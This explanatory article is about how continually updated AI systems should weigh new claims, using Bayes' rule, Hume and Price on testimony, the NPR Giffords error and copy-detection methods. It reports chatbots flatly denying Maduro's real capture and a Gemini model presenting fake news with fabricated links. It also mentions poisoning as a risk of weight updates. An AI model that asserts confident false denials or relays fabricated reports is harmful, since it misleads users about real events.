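# How Continually Updated AI Systems Should Weigh New Claims Against Settled Knowledge

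## How does a new claim enter an AI system, and what can go wrong?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns most of what it can state about the world during training. Its developer runs it over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, which are billions of numerical settings. The model's trained-in knowledge is what it can then state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. That knowledge ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest training data.

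Most chatbots now get around their training cutoff by searching the web, keeping notes from earlier conversations, receiving further training, and in some cases writing reference works that they or other systems later read. A continually updated AI system is one whose answers change after its first training for any of these reasons. Every such system may spread an error if it accepts a new claim too soon, and will deny something true if it resists too long. Journalists, encyclopedia editors and statisticians have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers have.

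Developers sometimes publish two cutoff dates, because a model may have seen little text about the last few months its training data covers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines a "reliable" cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that both dates are June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. The Claude apps also give the model the current date. Without it, a model has no direct way to tell whether a week or two years have passed since its training data ended.

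### Four routes

The quickest route is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when it receives a question and gives them to the model as input. A claim that arrives this way can affect the very next answer, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the conversation, because the model's weights do not change. If the claim is wrong, nobody has to remove it from the model, but somebody has to correct the source on the web, or a later search may find it again.

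Stored memory lasts longer because the system saves a piece of text and supplies it to the model again in later requests. The claim takes effect from the next relevant conversation and stays until someone deletes or overwrites it. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* stresses that the model doesn't change. The first version of the Continual Learning Bench covered only saved conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories and notepads, and no method that alters weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes approaches of this kind as comparatively cheap, easy to inspect and reversible. But being easy to inspect and reverse helps only if someone checks the saved text. Otherwise, a mistaken note can come back in conversation after conversation, and the user may never see where it came from.

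Developers add claims to their own products in much the same way, through the system prompt, a text that the model receives at the start of every conversation. The prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States and gave the date of the inauguration. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because its training data ended too early and included a lot about his false claim to have won in 2020. The added sentence worked immediately. Anthropic dropped it from the prompt for Claude 4.7, which no longer needed it because its reliable cutoff was January 2026.

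A later prompt, for Claude Opus 5, included a notice about a suspension connected with US export controls. According to the instructions Willison quotes, the model should confirm the events, which happened after its training data ended, and check for newer information if it can search. This is a sensible way to give a model recent news, because the notice includes both the claim and a warning that it may go out of date.

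Further training is a slower way for a new claim to enter a model than a search or a prompt, and it is much harder to undo. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces a system prompt dated 1 September, two months after the model's cutoff, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. A claim that first appeared in July was too late for Fable 5.1's training data but could still reach the model through a search or a prompt. Once a claim is in the weights, it stays for as long as people use that version, and possibly in later versions too. To remove it, the developer has to train or edit the model again and then test whether the change has damaged anything else.

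Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how developers mix old material with new to partly prevent a model from forgetting what it learned before. They also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable layers on top. An operator can later remove these layers, but that also removes everything the model learned through them, so it is a clumsy way to withdraw one false statement.

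Few deployed systems in late 2026 appear to update their own weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual process, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and then releases it. The model does not learn while users are talking to it. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes the nearest thing to an exception, a coding model that is trained on its interactions with users, with a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours. Even there, the company retrains the model, and the training signal comes from people using a programming tool, which is very different from deciding whether a news report is true.

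Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a language model adjusts its own weights. The model has some 27 billion weights, and the hard part is working out which ones to change. The researchers tested the method by giving the model a "broken" version of itself to repair, and larger models made better repairs. Downes thinks the paper could prove to be a turning point. The paper leaves open how a model should choose what to learn when nobody has told it which version is broken. Gradient Flow calls routine weight updates a problem of trust for related reasons, because a team needs good answers on poisoning (the deliberate planting of false material), forgetting and rollback before allowing them.

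The last route is through reference pages that an AI system writes itself, whether in a company's internal wiki or in a public work such as Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025. A claim on such a page takes effect as soon as some system retrieves the page, and it lasts until a human or machine editor revises it. Deleting the page is easy, but it is hard to find its copies and the other pages that relied on it. Only this route also carries the risk that a system will later read its own page and treat it as outside confirmation.

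A claim that enters by one route can spread to others. A chatbot may retrieve a doubtful claim, save it as a memory and use that memory to write a reference page, which a developer may later collect as training data. The claim is then much harder to remove, even though it is no better supported than before.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

An AI system can resist a true new claim for too long. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, as Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, rejected the premise of the question and suggested that any such claims probably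 came from misinformation. By Wired's account, Claude also balked at first, but then searched and answered correctly. Google's chatbot also got the story right.

Accurate reports were already on the web when Barrett asked, but Wired described the wrong answers as expected behavior because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (CJR, 2026) reports that the center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got the correct answer, which ChatGPT had found by searching. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so if the cutoff had been the limit, the second answer should also have been wrong. The center attributed the error to "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools."

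Chatbots do not search for every question because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait. An automatic router uses the wording and context of a request to determine whether to search or rely on what the model learned in training. The companies do not disclose how their routers work. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this led the system to use less computing on the answer. News of a captured president looks rather like a hoax, and a router that uses less computing on such questions will tend to fail on the most surprising true events, where a search matters most.

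Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, blames a deeper problem, which is that the models lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. Marcus also found that ChatGPT gave better answers a couple of hours after Barrett's test, and suspected that OpenAI had already patched the problem by hand. That would weaken the Tow Center's comparison, since its question on 5 January might have gone to a repaired product. It still would not support the training cutoff as an explanation, because a repair that fast must have changed when the system searched or what text it received, not what the model had learned in training. Any repair may also have been incomplete. Republic World (2026), in an article updated on 5 January, reported a separate test in which Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture while ChatGPT still treated it as speculation. The Tow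 Center's diagnosis fits these results best, although it is an inference about a router that outsiders cannot inspect.

ChatGPT lacked the news because it did not search, but that does not explain why it answered with a flat no. A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has no evidence either way about a raid in January 2026, so the accurate reply would have been that it could not tell without searching. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic now instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it cannot verify without search, and to say that its older information may be out of date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text applies to some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on. Models also do not always follow the instructions they are given.

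Chatbots are sometimes right to reject a question's premise. When reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them corrected the question. Chatbots also make the opposite error of repeating a false report because it turned up in a search. British fact-checkers at Full Fact found a Gemini model describing interventions by King Charles III in London's affairs that never took place, with links to fake news articles as evidence. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* found that by February 2026 the best chatbots in its audit were answering more than nine in ten questions about same-day news correctly, so Barrett's result was not typical of what these systems could do. Even so, a search on the day of the raid would not have settled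 everything. The arrest was real, but AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* found that one widely shared picture of it, equally new, was a fake made with Google's image-generation tools.

### How new a claim is, and how well people have checked it

Most new claims are uncertain because they have had little checking, but newness and uncertainty are different properties. A provisional claim is one that somebody has reported but nobody has yet adequately checked, whatever its date. A settled claim has passed checks by several independent routes and survived attempts to refute it. Age alone does not settle a claim. For example, "Brazilian aardvark", a nickname for the coati that a student made up and added to Wikipedia in 2008, had years to become familiar, but that did not make it any truer.

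A good example of the reverse came from mathematics in November 2026. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is among the most common operations in computing. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and mathematicians have since looked for the smallest power that any method can reach, which they call the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. By 2024 the best known method had reached about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

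The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. The result came in two parts, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On 2 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a method with exponent 9/4 exists. Human mathematicians soon proved this in other ways and extended it, and Shpilka (2026) published an account of it that month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two grids with 10,000 rows takes a trillion operations at n³, a billion at n^2.25, and a hundred million at the hoped-for n².

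The claim is secure this early because of how it has been checked. OpenAI wrote the theorem about the exponent and its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The Lean version leaves out division, which the written paper allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite number systems. By 5 December, an outside group, Go Check Yourself, had rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files and checked it with two separate programs. The complete result was then eleven days old, and people had examined it more strictly than most of what any model learned in training.

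The source and date of a claim are poor substitutes for checking it. OpenAI's result belongs to a large collection of machine-generated mathematics, and in October the company withdrew three papers in that collection after a sign error was discovered. None of the three had a formal proof. Someone who judged by date or publisher would have given those papers the same weight as the theorem about matrices.

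A model with a June 2026 cutoff, answering from its training, would probably still give 2.371 as the best figure known and 2 as the likely truth. The figure of 2.371 was correct when people wrote it down, but 2 was only ever a conjecture, however often people repeated it.

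## How far should new reports move a well-supported belief?

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its simplest form it is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim's prior odds are its odds of being true before a report of it arrives, and its posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 1 to 999 mean one chance in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

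Suppose a river floods overnight, and an AI system that advises travelers has to decide whether a bridge is still standing. About one bridge in a thousand collapses in floods of this size, so the prior odds that this one has fallen are 1 to 999. A local news site then reports that the bridge has collapsed. If such sites report a real collapse within the hour half the time, and falsely report a collapse 1% of the time when a bridge is still standing, the likelihood ratio is 50. The odds rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

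Counting cases gives the same answer, though it may seem too low for a report from a fairly good site. Out of 100,000 bridges in such floods, 100 fall, and the site reports 50 of those collapses. The other 99,900 stay up, but the site wrongly reports that 999 of them have fallen. So only 50 of its 1,049 collapse reports are true.

A report from a second site with the same record that sent its own reporter to the river multiplies the odds by 50 again, and so does one from a third. If the second and third sites always copy the first, their reports add no evidence, because they would have published the same story whether or not the bridge had fallen.

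| Reports of the collapse | Odds, if the sites are independent | Probability, if the sites are independent | Probability, if later sites copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 50 to 999 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Two | 2,500 to 999 | 71.4% | 4.8% |
| Three | 125,000 to 999 | 99.2% | 4.8% |

A better-supported belief takes more evidence to overturn. If the prior odds were 1 to 999,999, three independent reports would raise the probability of a collapse to only 11%, and a fourth would raise it to 86%.

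A lack of reports is also evidence. If a site reports half of all real collapses within an hour, and an hour passes without a report, the odds of a collapse fall by roughly half. If one site reports the collapse and two equally good ones have nothing about it, the probability is a little over 1%. A system that searches only for pages about a collapse will miss this evidence because it doesn't count the sites that published nothing.

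False alarms usually matter more than missed stories. If the first site reported every real collapse instead of half of them, its likelihood ratio would only double, to 100. If it cut its false reports from 1% to 0.1%, the ratio would rise to 500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competing explanation is that the bridge is fine and the site is wrong, and a report undermines it only if the site rarely reports collapses that didn't happen. A single machine-checked proof could settle the exponent of matrix multiplication within days because a proof checker almost never accepts a faulty proof.

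Nobody knows these numbers exactly for a real bridge, but rough estimates are often good enough. With a likelihood ratio of 20 or 100 instead of 50, the collapse would still be unlikely after one report, with a probability of 2% or 9%. It is much easier to misjudge whether the sites are independent.

### Hume's miracles and Price's lottery

In his 1748 essay "Of Miracles", the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people trust testimony because experience has taught them that witnesses are usually right. But experience has also taught them that witnesses sometimes lie or make mistakes, whereas it has shown no exceptions to the laws of nature. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life therefore has to weigh a mixed record against a perfect one. Hume concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it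 endeavours to establish".

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule makes this precise. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 999 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 999 to become more likely true than false. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, the philosopher Peter Millican (2025) credits Hume with identifying what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, the habit of considering how reliable a test or witness is but forgetting how rare the event is.

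Richard Price, a Welsh minister who had arranged to publish Bayes' work, thought that Hume's rule would make people reject much that they rightly believe. John Earman reprints Price's reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine stories of uncommon events, such as a person living to a hundred or a woman having triplets. A reader who dismissed all nine because each event is rarer than a newspaper error would be wrong about six of them. Price also pointed out that any particular lottery result is far less likely than a mistake in the newspaper, yet people believe the printed result without hesitation.

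The likelihood ratio accounts for both Hume's view and Price's, though the two seem to contradict each other. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through two cases in 1814 that show how. In one, a number is drawn from an urn holding a thousand, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was 79. The prior odds that 79 was drawn are 1 to 999, as they were for the bridge. If 79 was drawn, the witness will announce it 90% of the time. If another number was drawn, the witness will lie 10% of the time, but only one in 999 of those lies will be 79, because there are 999 false numbers to choose from. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9,000, and the probability that 79 was drawn is 90%, the same as the witness's reliability, as Price would have expected.

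In the other case, which is the kind Hume had in mind, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces a white ball. The prior odds are still 1 to 999. But someone who sees a black ball and wants to lie can only say "white", so the witness falsely reports white in 10% of the draws that produce a black ball. The likelihood ratio is only 9, and the probability that the ball was white is 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%.

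Price went too far in claiming that improbability as such never weakens testimony. In one of Price's own examples, a ball is drawn from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that it is black. Price put the odds that the report is true at nine to one, but they are one to eleven. Millican finds the opposite fault in Hume, who overlooked how many different ways a report can be false. Millican's corrected maxim compares the probability of the event with the probability of a false report of that particular event. By this test, one report of the fallen bridge is not enough, because false reports of a collapse (1%) are more common than collapses (0.1%).

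Price also noticed that people would readily believe that ticket 1500 had come first in a lottery but would hesitate over ticket 1, although the two are equally likely. The hesitation is reasonable because a person inventing a result is more likely to choose a striking one. Laplace calculated that if a witness has a reason to favor number 79 and names it in one lie out of nine, the probability that 79 was really drawn drops from 90% to 7.5%. The capture of Nicolás Maduro was also the kind of striking claim that people are more likely to invent, so a chatbot had good reason to look for better sources.

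Hume's argument can justify rejecting true reports of surprising discoveries. He thought that an Indian prince who had never seen ice reasoned justly when he refused to believe the first reports of it. Price discussed a similar story about a king of Siam and blamed the king's mistake on ignorance. He argued that an event which always happens in certain circumstances may not happen when the circumstances change. The king's lifetime of evidence about water all came from a hot country. The same caution applies to an AI system with thousands of documents supporting a belief, if they all describe conditions that no longer hold.

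### When several reports amount to one

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, replied to Hume in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could establish any event, however improbable, if each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that the witnesses need only be more likely to report the event when it has happened than when it has not. A news site that reported 90% of real collapses but also wrongly reported the collapse of 60% of standing bridges would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a single report from it would be nearly useless. Yet if eighteen such sites independently reported that the bridge had fallen, they would more likely than not be right.

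Babbage's argument depends on the sources being independent. For Bayes' rule, two sources are independent if someone who already knew whether the claim was true could learn nothing about one source's report by reading the other's. Copying breaks this condition, and even a little of it can seriously weaken the argument.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second site repeats whatever the first one published about the bridge. If the first report is true, the chance of a second report rises from 50% to 55%. If it is false, the chance rises from 1% to about 11%. The second report's likelihood ratio therefore falls from 50 to about 5, and the two reports together make a collapse 20% likely instead of 71%. If the chance of copying is 50%, a collapse is 7% likely. A system with no information about how two sites got their stories should not count them as two full confirmations.

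Even witnesses who have never communicated can share a mistake. Arif Ahmed's *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) uses this point to defend Hume. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) describes Ahmed's central example, in which hundreds of honest and skeptical people sit in sealed cells around a stage. Each writes that a man walked across a tank of water. They cannot have influenced one another, but if the man was a good illusionist, the trick that fooled one of them would probably have fooled them all. After the first few reports, the rest do little to show whether the audience saw a miracle or an illusion.

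When reports share a possible cause of error, adding more of them strengthens the evidence only up to a limit. Suppose that when a bridge is standing, there is still one chance in a thousand that the police will mistakenly name it in a message about a collapse, and that every local site will then report the message. The combined likelihood ratio of the sites' reports cannot exceed 1,000, however many sites carry the story. If the prior odds of a collapse are 1 to 999, even a hundred such reports cannot raise its probability much above 50%.

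A different kind of evidence can get past this ceiling. In Ahmed's example, a witness underneath the tank might notice wires or supports that the audience could not see. For the bridge, a traffic camera or an engineer on the riverbank would help more than another site that gets its information from the police. Philosophical Disquisitions compares this with a murder investigation in which any number of laboratories may agree that a suspect's DNA was at the scene, but their agreement does nothing to rule out an innocent explanation.

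Babbage's result is mathematically sound, but it requires a kind of independence that real witnesses seldom have. Ahmed's argument applies only when the reports are all of the same kind and a single cause could have misled every witness, so large numbers of witnesses can still be valuable in other cases.

### How NPR reported a death that had not happened

On 8 January 2011, a gunman shot Gabrielle Giffords, a member of the US Congress, at a shopping center in Tucson, Arizona. The public radio network NPR announced in its 2:01 p.m. newscast that she had died, but she was in surgery and survived. NPR's executive editor, Dick Meyer, apologized the next day in *Editor's Note* (2011) and explained that the information had come from two different government sources, one of them in the county sheriff's department.

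NPR had therefore met the usual newsroom standard of two sources, but Alicia Shepard, NPR's ombudsman, found that neither had accurate first-hand information. According to MPR News' *How NPR pronounced Gabrielle Giffords dead* (2011), the congressional source had heard about the death in a meeting on Capitol Hill. The other report came through Mark Moran, the news director of a Phoenix radio station, who got his information from law enforcement sources, one of the station's reporters and "very early reports on NPR.org". NPR was thus relying partly on its own coverage. This is circular sourcing, in which a source seems to confirm a claim but actually copied it from the outlet it is meant to support.

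NPR also had evidence that the story was wrong. MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011) reports that someone sitting outside the operating room with Giffords' mother called Ted Robbins, an NPR correspondent in Tucson, shortly after the newscast and begged him to have NPR stop reporting the death. Robbins called NPR immediately, but the network stood by the story because it had two sources.

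Counting sources was a mistake here because the caller was in a far better position to know. In the bridge example, three independent reports raise the probability of a collapse to 99%. Suppose an engineer then calls from the bridge to say it is standing, and assume the engineer would be a thousand times less likely to say so if it had fallen. The probability of a collapse drops to 11%. One witness with direct knowledge can outweigh three independent reports from a distance, and NPR's two sources probably were not independent.

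Other news organizations repeated the error within minutes. Fox News announced the death at 2:18 p.m., based on NPR's report and a source of its own, according to an account carried by 6abc, a Philadelphia television station. CNN repeated NPR's report and quickly added that it had confirmed the news. Reuters cited NPR in a story on the front of Yahoo! News, and CBS interrupted a basketball game to report the death. Wikipedia's article on Giffords followed the news reports. Bill Shaw, who ran the Tucson television station KVOA, later explained its mistake to a local newspaper. "When we reported it, NPR, FOX News and CNN had already reported it," he said, as quoted by Adweek.

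Shaw's station had seen three famous outlets report the same story. An editor following Wikipedia's advice to wait for two or three sources would have had them within twenty minutes. Some of the networks said they had confirmed the story themselves, but the rumor had reached both a sheriff's department and a congressional office, and it could easily have reached the networks' contacts too.

NPR appears to have been the first national outlet to report the shooting, after a witness's husband called public radio. 6abc suggests that this success gave NPR's later report more weight than it deserved. Being right about the shooting did not give NPR better access to information from the operating room. Dan Rather, the former CBS anchor, blamed shrinking newsrooms that relied on one another's reporting, and admitted that an anchor in 2011 would probably have followed NPR.

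Several organizations did better. ABC mentioned the reports of Giffords' death but also quoted her communications director, who said she was alive. The Associated Press never reported the death. Poynter (2012), the journalism institute, credits local media in Arizona with never reporting her dead, though KVOA did. Most local reporters had better contacts and relied on what those contacts told them. The silence of the Associated Press and of well-placed local outlets was a reason to doubt the story.

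Shepard told Poynter that NPR had failed to ask each source, "How do you know that?" The answers would have shown that one source was passing on talk from a meeting and that the other was relying partly on NPR. An AI system can apply the same test to a web page by checking whether the page names a witness or a document, or only another news outlet.

The false report that Giffords had died was believable because most people who are shot in the head die. Her death, unlike the collapse of the bridge, had a high prior probability, so it would not have taken much evidence to make it more likely than not. Editors tend to be suspicious of improbable claims, but they can accept a probable one with very little checking, even when a mistake would do great harm.

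### Programs that detect copying

Computer scientists faced the same problem when they combined databases from many websites. The sites often disagreed about simple facts, and a majority vote could give the wrong answer because some sites had copied from others. In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava published a method that estimates how accurate each source is and detects copying at the same time.

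Two accurate sources will agree on many facts because both are right, so agreement alone does not show copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that shared mistakes are a much better clue. Suppose two websites are each right 80% of the time, and every question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they will both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer only once in 2,500 questions. If one site copies everything from the other, they will share the right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favor of copying is therefore only 1.25 for a shared right answer, but 500 for a shared wrong one. The reasoning is the same as in Laplace's lottery, where a lying witness could have named any of 999 false numbers.

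This leaves a circular problem. A program needs to know which answers are wrong to find the copiers, but it needs to discount the copiers to know which answers are wrong. It gets around this by repeating a series of estimates:

1. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, for example by giving every source an equal vote.
2. It estimates each source's accuracy from how often the source agrees with those answers.
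3. It estimates the probability that each source copied from each of the others, paying most attention to the mistakes they share.
4. It votes again, giving more weight to accurate sources and less to probable copies, and then goes back to the second step until the answers stop changing.

Accuracy also helps to show which site copied from the other. If the facts that two sites share are much less accurate than the rest of one site's material, that site probably copied them from the other. *Data Fusion* illustrates the danger of counting copies as separate votes. In its example of five sources, two copy from a third, and one of the copiers adds errors. A simple vote would let those three outvote the two independent sources, although only one of the three had any information of its own.

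Later work dealt with harder cases. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a version of the method for facts that change over time, which also measures how quickly a source picks up a new value and how many of its updates are correct. Another version looks for several sites copying from one source and for copies of copies, patterns that a program comparing only two sites at a time can misread. *Exploiting Source-Object Network to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (2016) notes that AccuCopy, the version that accounts for both accuracy and copying, had the highest precision of all the methods in an earlier comparison.

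In their 2015 paper *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues at Google applied related ideas to the whole web. Search engines had mainly rated a page by the links pointing to it. Dong and colleagues instead rated a page by whether its facts seemed correct, and tried to separate the page's own errors from those their software made when reading it.

These methods have two weaknesses that matter for breaking news. If most sources have copied the same error, the first round of voting may select it, and the program will then lower its rating of the independent sources that disagree. The methods also work best when there are many facts to compare and many ways to get each one wrong. The question of whether Giffords was dead had only one wrong answer, so two outlets could easily have made the same mistake independently. The words "NPR reports" in a story would have been better evidence of copying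 than the shared error.

Chatbots that search the web have a harder version of this task, because they read prose instead of tables. A website can use a language model to reword a story, which removes the shared phrases and misspellings that would have revealed the copying. Current models are also easily swayed by repetition. The 2009 estimates of accuracy and copying are still useful, but for a new event a system also has to trace each story back to the person or document it came from.

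### How sure is sure enough?

What to do with a claim depends on how probable it is and on how harmful it would be to be wrong about it. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) divide the burden of proof into an evidential burden and a prudential one, and connect the distinction with Bayesian probabilities and with error management theory, which deals with mistakes that are not equally harmful. For an AI system, this means that the same claim can be good enough for one use but not for another.

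Let F be the harm from acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and M the harm from failing to act on one that turns out to be true. If the claim has probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F from acting and p × M from not acting. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than F / (F + M). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if acting on a false claim is nine times as bad as failing to act on a true one.

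The travel system must decide whether to tell drivers that a local site has reported the bridge's collapse, whether to state that the bridge has collapsed, and whether to write the collapse into a permanent record. The downsides of each action should be measured against the next most cautious option.

The system can pass on the report or say nothing. If it passes on the report and the bridge is standing, a driver may take an unnecessary detour. If it says nothing and the bridge has fallen, the harm could easily be 49 times as great. Passing on the report is therefore better if the probability that the bridge has fallen is above 1 in 50, or 2%. After one report that probability is 4.8%, so the system should pass on the report and name the site.

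**Stating the collapse as fact** should be compared with giving an attributed warning, which will already have made most drivers careful. If the bridge has fallen, a flat statement therefore adds only a small benefit, say 1. If the bridge is standing, the statement may close a route that an ambulance needs and may damage trust in later warnings, a harm of 9. The system therefore needs to be 90% sure that the bridge has fallen. Two independent reports, which give a probability of 71%, are not enough, but three are.

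Instead of storing the claim permanently, the system can keep it as a provisional entry with its source and date. This gives later users nearly everything that a permanent entry would, so the benefit of making it permanent is again about 1. But a false permanent entry can mislead everyone who relies on it until somebody notices. If the total harm is 199, the threshold for storing the claim permanently is 99.5%. Three independent reports fall just short, at 99.2%, and a fourth would bring the probability to 99.98%.

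If every later report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 4.8% no matter how many there are. The system may keep relaying the original report, but it should never state or store the collapse as a fact. A system that counts copies as separate sources would cross the threshold for stating the collapse as a fact at the third report and the threshold for storing it permanently at the fourth.

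Attributing an error to its source reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. "NPR reports that Giffords has died" was true, but her family and the public still heard that she was dead, and other outlets could count it as a source. ABC's version was better because it included the denial from her communications director. A useful attribution includes who made the claim, how they knew, and any good evidence against it.

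The Giffords case called for a very high threshold because a false report of a death causes great distress, while a short delay in reporting a true one does the public almost no harm. Meyer accepted this in WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report*, saying that there was no rush for NPR and that an announcement of life or death needs more than two sources. Meyer added that the quality of the sources also matters: "Two wrong sources who are official doesn't do you any good."

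A flood warning is different because delay can kill people, so the system should relay one on weaker evidence, as long as it makes clear how weak the evidence is. The threshold for storing a claim also depends on how easily the system can withdraw it. If the travel system could find and correct every use of a false entry within a day, the harm from storing it might fall from 199 to 19. The threshold would then be 95%, and three independent reports would be enough.

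## Has the world changed, or was the old belief wrong?

The bridge in the flood example had either fallen or not, and each report helped show which. But many of the claims an AI system has to correct were true when people wrote them down and stopped being true later.

Suppose a system has stored the claims that Anna Berg, an imaginary politician, is her country's prime minister and that she was born in 1961. It then reads in one reliable report that Carl Dahl replaced Berg as prime minister on Monday, and in another that a historian has found Berg's birth certificate, which gives her birth year as 1963.

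Both reports contradict a stored claim, but the system should treat the two old claims differently. Berg was prime minister until Monday, so the system should keep that claim and add an end date, because it will need the claim to answer questions about who led the country last year. The 1961 birth date was never right, so the system should mark it as false and recalculate anything that depended on it, such as Berg's age when she took office. It also has a reason to trust the source of that date a little less, whereas the sources that called Berg prime minister made no mistake.

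*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes an update, which keeps a set of beliefs current when the world changes, from a revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. One of its examples of an update is an instruction to a database to raise Joe's salary by 5%, which doesn't imply that the old salary was an error.

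A system that mistakes an update for a revision will deny that Berg ever led the country. It isn't always obvious whether a report calls for an update or a revision. If the official death toll of an earthquake rises from 12 to 30, some of the injured may have died since the first count, or rescuers may have found people who had already died by then. The 2026 results on matrix multiplication called for both an update to the best known exponent and a revision of the common belief that the true exponent was 2.

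The difference also affects what a system can infer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), someone knows there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If they learn there is a book, they can conclude there is no magazine. If they learn that somebody has since put a book on the table, they can't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each claim. "There is only one of them on the table" then applies to the earlier time and "there is a book on the table" to the later one, so the two together imply nothing about the magazine.

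### The AGM theory

The standard theory of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. Expansion adds a sentence to the set, and contraction removes one without asserting its opposite. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found that language models often abandon a conclusion when they lose one of several reasons for it.

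Revision combines the two operations. If K is the set of beliefs and p is the new claim, then

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In words, the system first withdraws any belief that p is false, and then adds p.

Suppose the system now believes that Berg was born in 1963 and that her brother Erik is two years younger, which implies that he was born in 1965. It then learns that Erik was born in 1967, so it has to give up either Berg's birth year or the two-year gap. The AGM method finds the largest sets of old beliefs that don't rule out 1967. For a short list like this there are two, one containing Berg's birth year and the other the gap. The method selects the better set, or keeps only what the two have in common if neither is better. Berg's birth year comes from a certificate, so if the gap comes from a magazine profile, the system should drop the gap.

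The ranking of beliefs has to come from outside the logic. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by how useful they are in inquiry, so that people would give up a single observation before a law of nature. This would stop people from rejecting a law of physics because of a faulty thermometer, but it would also have kept the king of Siam believing that water never turns solid.

The most controversial of AGM revision's six basic rules is the success postulate, which requires the revised beliefs to always include the new claim. After one report, a travel system that followed it would have accepted that the bridge had collapsed, when the probability was 4.8%. If two websites contradicted each other, the system would accept whichever it had read last, and would switch back if it reread the first.

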